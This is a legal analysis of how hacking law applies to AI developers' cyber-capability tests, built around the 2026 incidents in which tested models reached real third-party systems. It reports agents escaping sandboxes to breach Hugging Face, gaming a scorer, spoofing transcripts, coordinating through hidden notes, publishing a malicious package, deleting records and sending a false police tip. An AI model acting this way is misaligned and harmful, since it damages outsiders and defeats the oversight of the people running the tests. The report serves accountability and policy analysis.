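# How the law treats AI developers' tests of their own models' hacking ability

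## What developers test, and where the law comes in

A cyber-capability test measures how well an AI model can find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them to break in. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and so do outside evaluators, which include firms and public institutes. The tester gives the model a target and some tools, usually switches off the filters that make a released model refuse dangerous requests, and records how far it gets.

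Breaking into a computer without permission from whoever controls it is a crime in most countries. Most tests run on the tester's own machines, where hacking law rarely applies. But in the summer of 2026, several tests reached systems that belonged to third parties, and even a test that stays on the tester's machines can produce working attacks on software that millions of people use. Legislators wrote the main hacking statutes long before anyone ran such tests, so the relevant rules are spread across hacking offences, protections for security researchers, controls on attack tools, civil liability and the newer AI statutes.

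### Why developers test

Developers tie their own safety rules to the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of capability and requires stronger safeguards at each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

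A result near that threshold changes what the company does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level. By September 1 it had decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI was guarding against two dangers, a malicious user and a model that takes harmful action nobody asked for. The second danger exists inside the company before any release, and a test of hacking ability is an obvious place for it to arise.

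### How a test runs

ExploitGym, a public set of 869 tasks that OpenAI used to test Astra, has all the usual parts of such a test. Each task starts from a known flaw in real software. Of the tasks, 502 involve ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 involve V8 (the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser) and 186 involve the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to build an attack that runs its own commands on a separate target machine. To prove that the attack worked, the model must retrieve a "flag", a freshly generated string on the target. Another AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. The model gets no credit for partial progress, though other benchmarks give some.

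The model works through a scaffold, software that lets it issue commands, read the output and try again for hours without human help. In its most demanding tests, OpenAI gave Astra debuggers, disassemblers (which turn compiled programs back into readable instructions), web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, matters as much as the tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens but allows 100 million on its simulated networks. Scores would probably still rise beyond 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI likewise treats its results as a lower bound. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do therefore always has a reason to add tools and time and to remove restraints.

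Testers turn safeguards off because, with the filters on, they may not be able to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because something blocked it. OpenAI (2026) said that some tests by outside partners use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability. AISI's *Incident Report*, published after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026, describes this as common practice.

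Testers agree less about the test environment, or sandbox, meaning the computers and network on which the test is meant to stay. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI ran on Astra keeps the model offline throughout. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access in its July test, because a human attacker would have it and the model needed to download tools. It now intends to make testers justify internet access each time. This is one of the design choices that matter most legally, because a model with no route out of the sandbox cannot enter a stranger's computer, as long as the isolation holds.

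Outside evaluators bring their own tasks and some independence, but they also share control of the test with the developer. The developer supplies a model and agrees to have its filters removed, while the evaluator writes the instructions and runs the machines. If the model then does damage, each organisation can blame the part of the test that the other controlled.

### Puzzles, simulated networks and unknown flaws

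In capture-the-flag puzzles, the model must break into one small system and retrieve a hidden flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles. No model had completed an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. Puzzle sets now quickly become too easy. OpenAI retired its old set because its models solved nearly all of it, and now uses 22 harder puzzles modelled on the kinds of software in its internal systems. Astra solved 10 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one.

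Because a real intrusion takes many skills in sequence and a puzzle tests only one, testers also build simulated networks, called cyber ranges. AISI's best-known range imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May 2026 AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished this range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. These ranges are easier than real networks because, as AISI acknowledges, they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results therefore support claims about attacks on small, poorly defended networks that the attacker has already entered, but not much beyond that.

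In the remaining kind of test, the tester plants no flaws. The model gets real, current software and a goal, such as running commands on the machine, and has to find its own way in. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, has 226 such challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, while its predecessor solved 34. In one, Astra built a working attack on a widely used open-source database using a previously unknown flaw. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did report successes against hardened software. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. When the experts realised that this copy lacked some standard protections, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The set-ups differed, and Irregular's had no public internet access, which may explain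 part of the gap.

Testers have a reason to move from known flaws to unknown ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known V8 flaws, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new set from flaws published after the model's training data ended, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. As models improve, meaningful tests increasingly need real software with real flaws, which are also present on other people's computers.

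### The legal terms

If a model under test breaks into a stranger's web server, the break-in can lead to both a criminal case and a civil one. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, seeks punishment, and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the server's owner typically sues for compensation and only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

Most serious offences require a state of mind, which lawyers call the fault element, as well as an act. The fault element ranges from intent and knowledge through recklessness (seeing a risk and taking it without good reason) down to negligence (missing a risk that a careful person would have seen). Hacking offences generally sit towards the top of that range, whereas a civil claim can often succeed on negligence. A model is not a legal person and cannot be guilty of anything, so a court would have to look for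 the fault element in the people and companies behind it.

Authorisation is permission from whoever controls a computer to access it. Liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030, the main federal hacking statute, depends largely on whether that permission was missing. Testers also use the word for the limit they set for a model, as OpenAI does when it writes that AISI's "authorization boundary" was the simulated network. A tester can give permission only for machines it controls, so its instructions to a model cannot supply a website owner's consent. A model that ignores its instructions but stays on the tester's own machines has not hacked anyone.

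A prosecutor may decline to bring a case even when the facts fit an offence. Much of the protection for security researchers in the United States comes from this prosecutorial discretion. The protection is fragile because a prosecutor's policy does not stop a private party from suing, and a later prosecutor can withdraw the policy.

Other protections are built into the rules. An exemption takes the conduct outside the rule. A defence lets the accused escape liability for conduct that does fit the offence, usually after bringing some evidence of their own. A safe harbour protects conduct that meets stated conditions. Some safe harbours are statutory, and others are a company's promise not to pursue researchers who follow its rules, which binds only that company. A tester can plan a test around a clear exemption, but it may find out whether a defence works only after it has been charged.

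### Four test cases

How these terms apply to a test depends on whose computer the model reaches, who gave permission, whose intent counts, whose software it attacks and who must be told. Four cases cover the main combinations.

Case A is a closed test on the developer's own machines, such as OpenAI's offline run of ExploitGym. The developer owns the computers and authorizes the test, so there is little basis for a hacking charge. The targets are copies of published software with known flaws. The remaining legal questions concern the working attack code that the test leaves behind and the results, which an AI statute may require the developer to disclose.

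In case B the model searches for unknown flaws in other people's software, as in OpenAI's tests on a browser and an operating-system kernel. The tester still owns the computers, but someone else wrote the software, and its licence may forbid reverse engineering. A successful search also gives the tester an attack that works against every user of the product until its maker fixes the flaw. OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches, and passed the findings to the maintainers. The questions of whether the law required that, and whether it restricts sharing such findings with anyone else, concern knowledge and tools more than access.

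Case C is a test on a live network with its owner's consent. In July 2026 AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration errors in their own research platform. More often the tester and the owner are different parties and a contract sets the scope, as in the long-established trade of penetration testing, where testers break into a client's systems at the client's request. In March 2026 Amazon's cloud business began selling penetration tests carried out by AI agents, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They also explain that consent is harder with agents because an agent's possible actions, unlike a traditional tool's, cannot be listed in advance, so an owner may agree to a test without being able to know what it will involve. The owner's permission also may not cover everything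 on the network, since a company's network usually contains machines and data that belong to others.

Case D is a test that reaches a stranger's system. In one of Irregular's tests of OpenAI models, the invented name of a fictional target matched a real web address. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. A model broke into the real website and operated it using login details it had found. The computer belonged to a stranger, and nobody had given permission. Intent is harder to judge, because the evaluator meant the model to attack a system, but not this one. Another question is who must be told. The affected parties in this incident received notice. For a graver incident that month, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident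 Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that state AI laws obliged OpenAI to report anything. That incident had begun as a case A test, on ExploitGym tasks in an environment meant to have no internet access, so a tester may not know which case applies until the run is over.

### Protections written for outsiders

Legal protections for security research are designed for an outsider who looks for flaws in someone else's product, reports them, and fears that the maker will sue or call the police. They protect good-faith research, which means looking for flaws in order to have them fixed, in a way designed to avoid harm.

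A developer that runs a cyber-capability test is measuring how well its own product attacks. In case A, nobody needs the flaws fixed, because they are already public. Case B comes closest to good-faith research, since the flaws are real and the makers hear about them, but the test was run to get a score and the reports came afterwards. A protection that depends on the researcher's purpose may or may not cover a tester who has two. Case D fits worst, because nobody at Irregular was studying the website that the model entered. It is therefore difficult to describe the intrusion as research on that site, in good faith or otherwise.

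Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that professional teams who simulate attackers work under written rules of engagement and established procedures for disclosing flaws, while teams who probe AI systems often have neither. Their paper is about attacks on AI systems, not attacks by them, so it is only indirect evidence here. But AISI's July test had such a gap. The instructions named several systems as off limits but did not tell the agents what they could do with an open internet connection. A penetration tester and a client would ordinarily settle that in writing before the test began.

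## The 2026 tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI models being tested broke into or misused computers whose owners were not involved in the tests. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Others included a security company, a German wiki and several government bodies.

The models reached these systems in three ways. In some tests, a configuration error left an internet connection open without the testers' knowledge. In OpenAI's July test, the models broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to close. In other tests, the tester deliberately gave the models internet access. The law may treat these cases differently because the tester's mistake differs. Failing to check a connection suggests carelessness, while a tester who deliberately puts a model online has accepted some risk and must rely on other controls to contain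 it. When a model breaks out, much depends on whether the tester had reason to expect it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a break-out

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not intend to release. The most detailed account is the technical report OpenAI published in August. The company ran the models without the filters, system prompts and automatic reviews it uses in its products. The models had no direct internet access but could download software packages through an internal server.

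On July 8, agents (copies of the models working through a scaffold) reached the public internet through that server. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, and they found some of its users' login credentials exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the "workers" that process its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and some internal data.

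The incident also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI acknowledged limited use of four accounts on outside services. On one service, the agents used a stranger's account to store credentials and files for the attack. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and attacked Hugging Face from there.

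Tasks that the models could not solve seem to have contributed. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving each other notes on the package server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

Two researchers from METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

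The investigators and OpenAI disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. According to noze's summary, the investigators concluded that the agents were trying to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. On either account, the agents were pursuing a score and were not trying to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

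The records may also be unreliable. OpenAI wrote that it had seen attempts to manipulate the record of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received. According to noze, the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Both statements could be true if they concern different records, but a court relying on a transcript would need to know which kind of record it was.

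OpenAI also limited the period the investigators examined. OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but Redwood's copy of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives the period as June 26 to July 13. Neither range includes May, when the first warning signs appeared, or the week when OpenAI discovered its role, so the evidence about what OpenAI knew at those times comes mainly from OpenAI.

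### Misconfigured environments at Irregular

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests in which Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, which Irregular ran. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The company attributes this access to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models kept their safety training but ran without the usual cyber filters and monitoring, and nobody had told them where they could and could not look for the flag.

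In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the real company in four separate runs, taken credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In a separate test, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

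In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model gained administrator access to a third party's system, altered settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task after determining it could not reach its target. Anthropic's July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

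Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. Telling a model that it is in a simulation therefore does little to protect third parties, and may give the model a reason to continue.

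All of this is Anthropic's own account. METR has agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that the OpenAI model that entered a real website because of a matching address was also in one of Irregular's environments, and that a Meta incident involved the same evaluator. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, says the agents in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases "broke out" of test sandboxes. That description is wrong for the Anthropic cases, and the difference matters when deciding who was at fault, because checking whether a machine is online doesn't require foreseeing a clever escape.

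### Tests with live internet access

AISI had deliberately put its agents online. Its July test involved Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 ran without its cyber safeguards. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. In one case, according to Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026), an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

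On October 9 Anthropic disclosed several milder incidents, some of them on government websites. Not all came from tests of hacking ability, but they raise the same question of what a model may do on a site whose owner has not agreed to a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing tasks on randomly selected websites when it found a form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police*. The model invented a sighting and submitted it. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and making purchases but did not mention forms. A spam filter stopped the tip before investigators saw it.

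Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website. All were incomplete, so the department did not process them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test that may explain such behaviour. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice government form. Several times, when the practice form failed to open or the model closed it by accident, it went to the real website and submitted the real form.

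Anthropic said that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Both have an interest in how the public sees the incidents. The known facts support Anthropic's claim that the harm was minimal more than they support any claim that the use was authorised.

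A case later in October involved Google's Gemini models, but the tester was a research company, Trajectory Labs, not Google. To see how agents behave when a task is impossible, Trajectory Labs asked them to obtain the official answers to non-existent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and told them never to stop or give up. On October 20 about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and internal records, according to AndreyEx's Russian-language article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and found their way back to the real server. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

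### OpenAI's other incidents

Several other OpenAI cases are harder to assign to one cause. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in September the company confirmed its agents had taken over DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki, and used it as a message board. The company also disclosed unintended activity on the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

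According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), an OpenAI agent went further in the incident involving Australia's Medicare portal, reading non-public files and writing files to an internal government server, and Australia opened a forensic investigation. Writing files matters legally because many hacking statutes treat altering a system separately from looking at it.

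The number of incidents may be much higher. Inc. Russia reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit filed in November, alleges that there were at least 80 and that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, mostly without publicity. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

### Discovery and disclosure

| Test | Intended internet access | Whose system | Who noticed | Time until public disclosure |
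|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | None | Hugging Face; users of other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 to 10 days |
| Anthropic, three incidents at Irregular | None | Three organisations | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, January incident at Irregular | None | Third parties | Anthropic | 7 to 8 months |
| AISI, July test | Open | Third parties on the live internet | AISI | 5 weeks at most |
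| Anthropic, tasks on websites | Live websites | Philadelphia police tip site | Anthropic | 12 weeks |
| Trajectory Labs, impossible task | Live website | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | 4 weeks at most |

Disclosure came fastest where the victim had noticed the attack. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert about its internal systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, which Hugging Face had already done. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

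Anthropic began its review two days later, prompted by OpenAI's announcement. It found the three incidents within two days and notified the organisations on July 27, but could reach only two of them at first. Neither had noticed anything, and they might never have learned of the incidents without OpenAI's announcement.

Finding an incident quickly did not help much when the search started late. The model sent the false police tip on July 18, but Anthropic did not discover it until September 28 and told the Philadelphia police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The section on reporting duties covers whether any law set a deadline for these notices.

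### What the developers knew beforehand

OpenAI had the most warning. On May 8 an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. By May 26 other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated project used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

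The later warnings came from ExploitGym itself. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on duty advised that it could continue. After the package server failed on July 4, OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. The company took the server offline, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. The agents were on the internet again on July 8, and on July 9 they got past the outbound controls by another route through the same type of server.

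Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. OpenAI could not have known about the flaw behind the July break-out, which was new. But it knew that this test had already led to a serious compromise of its package server, so another attempt was easy to foresee. It is less clear whose knowledge counts as the company's, since some employees had seen things that the leaders had not understood. California, which is suing OpenAI, takes a harsher view. Its justice department is quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* as saying that OpenAI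 "knowingly tested" such models without proper oversight.

Anthropic had less specific warning. By its account, neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. But Anthropic had earlier described reckless behaviour in its models. In April it had also started a company-wide effort to strengthen security, because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences, but it overlooked tests by outside evaluators. Anthropic has since admitted that it relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If someone had read the January transcript at the time, Anthropic might have found the problem before the other three incidents. It now asks evaluators to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the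 internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

AISI chose to connect its agents, so it knew they could reach strangers. But its test took place in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, when testers had much less experience of such incidents. Trajectory Labs ran its experiment three months later, after OpenAI had published its finding that persistent agents facing impossible tasks tend to look for a way around the rules. Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task, a real organisation's website and an order never to stop.

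## Hacking offences: permission and intent

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an easy hacking case. Without permission, the agents used other people's login details, exploited flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's machines and copied private code. Intent is harder to establish, because the CFAA punishes people and companies, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

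Congress passed the first federal computer-crime statute in 1984 and rewrote much of it in 1986. *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for members of Congress (Berris 2023), divides the modern Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) into seven kinds of conduct, which range from obtaining national secrets to extortion. The two most relevant to testers of AI models are obtaining information and causing damage. The statute applies to any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one outside the United States (GovInfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). In practice, that means every computer connected to the internet. The statute's definition of "person" includes companies, so prosecutors can charge a developer as well as its staff.

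### Permission to enter

The CFAA distinguishes access "without authorization", which it does not define, from access that "exceeds" authorisation. A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information in the computer that they have no right to obtain or alter in that way.

The leading case on that definition is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. A person exceeds authorised access only by entering areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. Looking at information they are allowed to access does not count, even if their motive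 is bad. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it.

Under this test, some of the 2026 incidents look more like misuse than hacking. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, it used a form that anyone could fill in, so it did not bypass any restriction on access. A false report may break other laws, but it makes a weak CFAA case.

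*United States of America versus Christopher Andrew Phillips* (Jones, 2007), a federal appeals court ruling, dealt with a student who had guessed Social Security numbers to get into a University of Texas training system. He argued that the site was public because anyone could see its login page. The court replied that seeing a login page gives nobody permission to go past it, and that only the university could grant that permission. Exploiting a software flaw can also count as access without permission. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying worm spread through flaws in mail and directory software. He had permission to use those programs for their normal functions, but not to get into other people's machines.

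Van Buren did not settle whether a barrier to access has to be technical. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that it remains uncertain whether terms of service or a cease-and-desist letter can also bar access. Under the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the part of the federal prosecutors' manual that covers the CFAA, prosecutors will not charge someone merely for breaking a public website's terms of service, but they will treat access as unauthorised once the owner has expressly withdrawn permission and the user has understood this.

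An early case about AI agents depended on the same point. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser logged in to Amazon accounts with the customers' consent and shopped for them. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, reports that the court granted a preliminary injunction, largely because Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. An appeals court was still considering the case, with the injunction on hold. If the appeals court upholds this reasoning, an account holder's consent will not be enough to authorize access when the platform has refused it.

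### Four offences and their fault elements

Four provisions matter most for a test that goes wrong. They differ in what the accused must have intended.

| Provision | Conduct | Fault required for the access | Fault required for the result | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Obtaining information by access without authorisation or beyond it | Intent | None stated | 1 year; 5 in aggravated cases |
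| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | No access needed, but the sending must be knowing | Intent to cause damage | 1 year; 10 if a listed harm follows |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Access without authorisation that causes damage | Intent | Recklessness | 1 year; 5 if a listed harm follows |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Access without authorisation that causes damage and loss | Intent | None stated | 1 year |

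Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information, so deleting records or altering settings counts, but copying a file may not. Loss covers the victim's reasonable costs, including the cost of investigating and restoring systems. The listed harms that raise the penalty include losses of at least $5,000 in a year and damage to ten or more computers. Serious tests can pass those thresholds quickly. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems, and Hugging Face's investigation and repairs almost certainly cost more than $5,000.

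The offence in (a)(2) is aggravated if, among other situations, someone commits it for commercial advantage. A prosecutor could argue that a developer tests its models for that reason, since the results help it decide what to sell. That argument would only raise the penalty, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access.

### Where recklessness fits

Shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their July incidents, three Ballard Spahr lawyers argued in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) that (a)(5)(B) of the CFAA already covers reckless testing. In their view, a company that disables a model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks could be acting recklessly.

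The provision's wording does not support so broad a reading. It covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, so the provision does not cover a tester who is only reckless about whether a model will enter a stranger's computer.

The Texas student's appeal concerned an earlier version of this provision, which Jones read the same way. The trial judge had told the jury to decide whether the student knowingly sent a program without permission. This instruction was slightly wrong, because the offence required him to have intended the unauthorised access. The conviction stood because the evidence of intent was overwhelming. The university had warned him three times about scanning other computers. His program tried up to six Social Security numbers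 a second, and when it crashed the university's system, he went back over the affected numbers to avoid missing a match.

Morris's case supports the same conclusion, although Cohen and colleagues cite it in support of their theory. As they stress, his worm spread and caused damage without further direction from him, but he had designed it to enter computers on which he had no account. He had tried to limit the harm by having the worm check whether a machine already held a copy. In case administrators faked the answer, he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and machines crashed across the country. The Second Circuit held that the government did not have to prove he intended the damage, because "intentionally" applied only to the access. It relied partly on the history of the 1986 amendments, in which Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to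 exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" entry.

Morris meant to gain access to computers and misjudged the consequences, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet altogether. The lawyers' other precedent, Bowen v. Porsche, has the same weakness, because Porsche deliberately sent the software update that caused unwanted damage to a customer's car. The court also decided only that the customer had alleged enough for a civil case.

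Few precedents deal with unintended access because human hackers rarely claim to have broken in by accident. In a study of hacking statutes, Kerr (2003) observed that defendants had accepted that they knew they had no permission, and had contested their state of mind only about the damage. The first rulings on access by an AI agent may well come from civil suits. These would matter to prosecutors too because, as Berris explains, courts have to interpret the CFAA the same way in civil and criminal cases.

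A prosecutor could try to rely on wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the accused must believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Alston & Bird suggest that the doctrine could reach an organisation that deploys a highly capable agent and deliberately avoids asking how it gets its results. The known facts about the 2026 tests do not fit the doctrine well. OpenAI investigated the compromise of its package server on July 4 and blocked the weaknesses it found before restarting. Anthropic was careless in reading only a sample of its transcripts, but there is no sign that it left the rest unread to stay ignorant. Wilful blindness is also a substitute for knowledge, while (a)(2), (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) require intentional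 access and (a)(5)(A) requires intent to cause damage.

### Whose intent counts

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has made the boldest case for treating the Hugging Face break-in as a crime. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports the argument he made to a Senate hearing around the start of October. Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened, the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's own confession.

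The comparison matters because American law is strict with companies whose employees commit crimes. Since New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909), federal courts have held companies criminally liable for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. A company can be convicted even if it prohibited the conduct. In United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972), an appeals court upheld the hotel chain's conviction although its purchasing agent had ignored instructions. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to improve a benchmark score, OpenAI could well have been guilty too, even if its rules forbade the break-in.

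But the rule attributes a human being's guilt to the company, and a model has no guilt to attribute. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. It treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it and not as an agent in the legal sense, so the industry's word "agent" is misleading here.

Some scholars would instead infer intent from what the software does. *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, an article on the legal news site Above the Law, cites Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue for understanding legal intent by its function and not as a metaphysical question. On that view, the agents plainly meant to enter Hugging Face, since they chose it as a target and tried one route after another. Even if a court agreed, it would need another rule to attribute the software's intent to the company. The CFAA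 contains no such rule, and courts are reluctant to fill gaps in a criminal statute against the accused.

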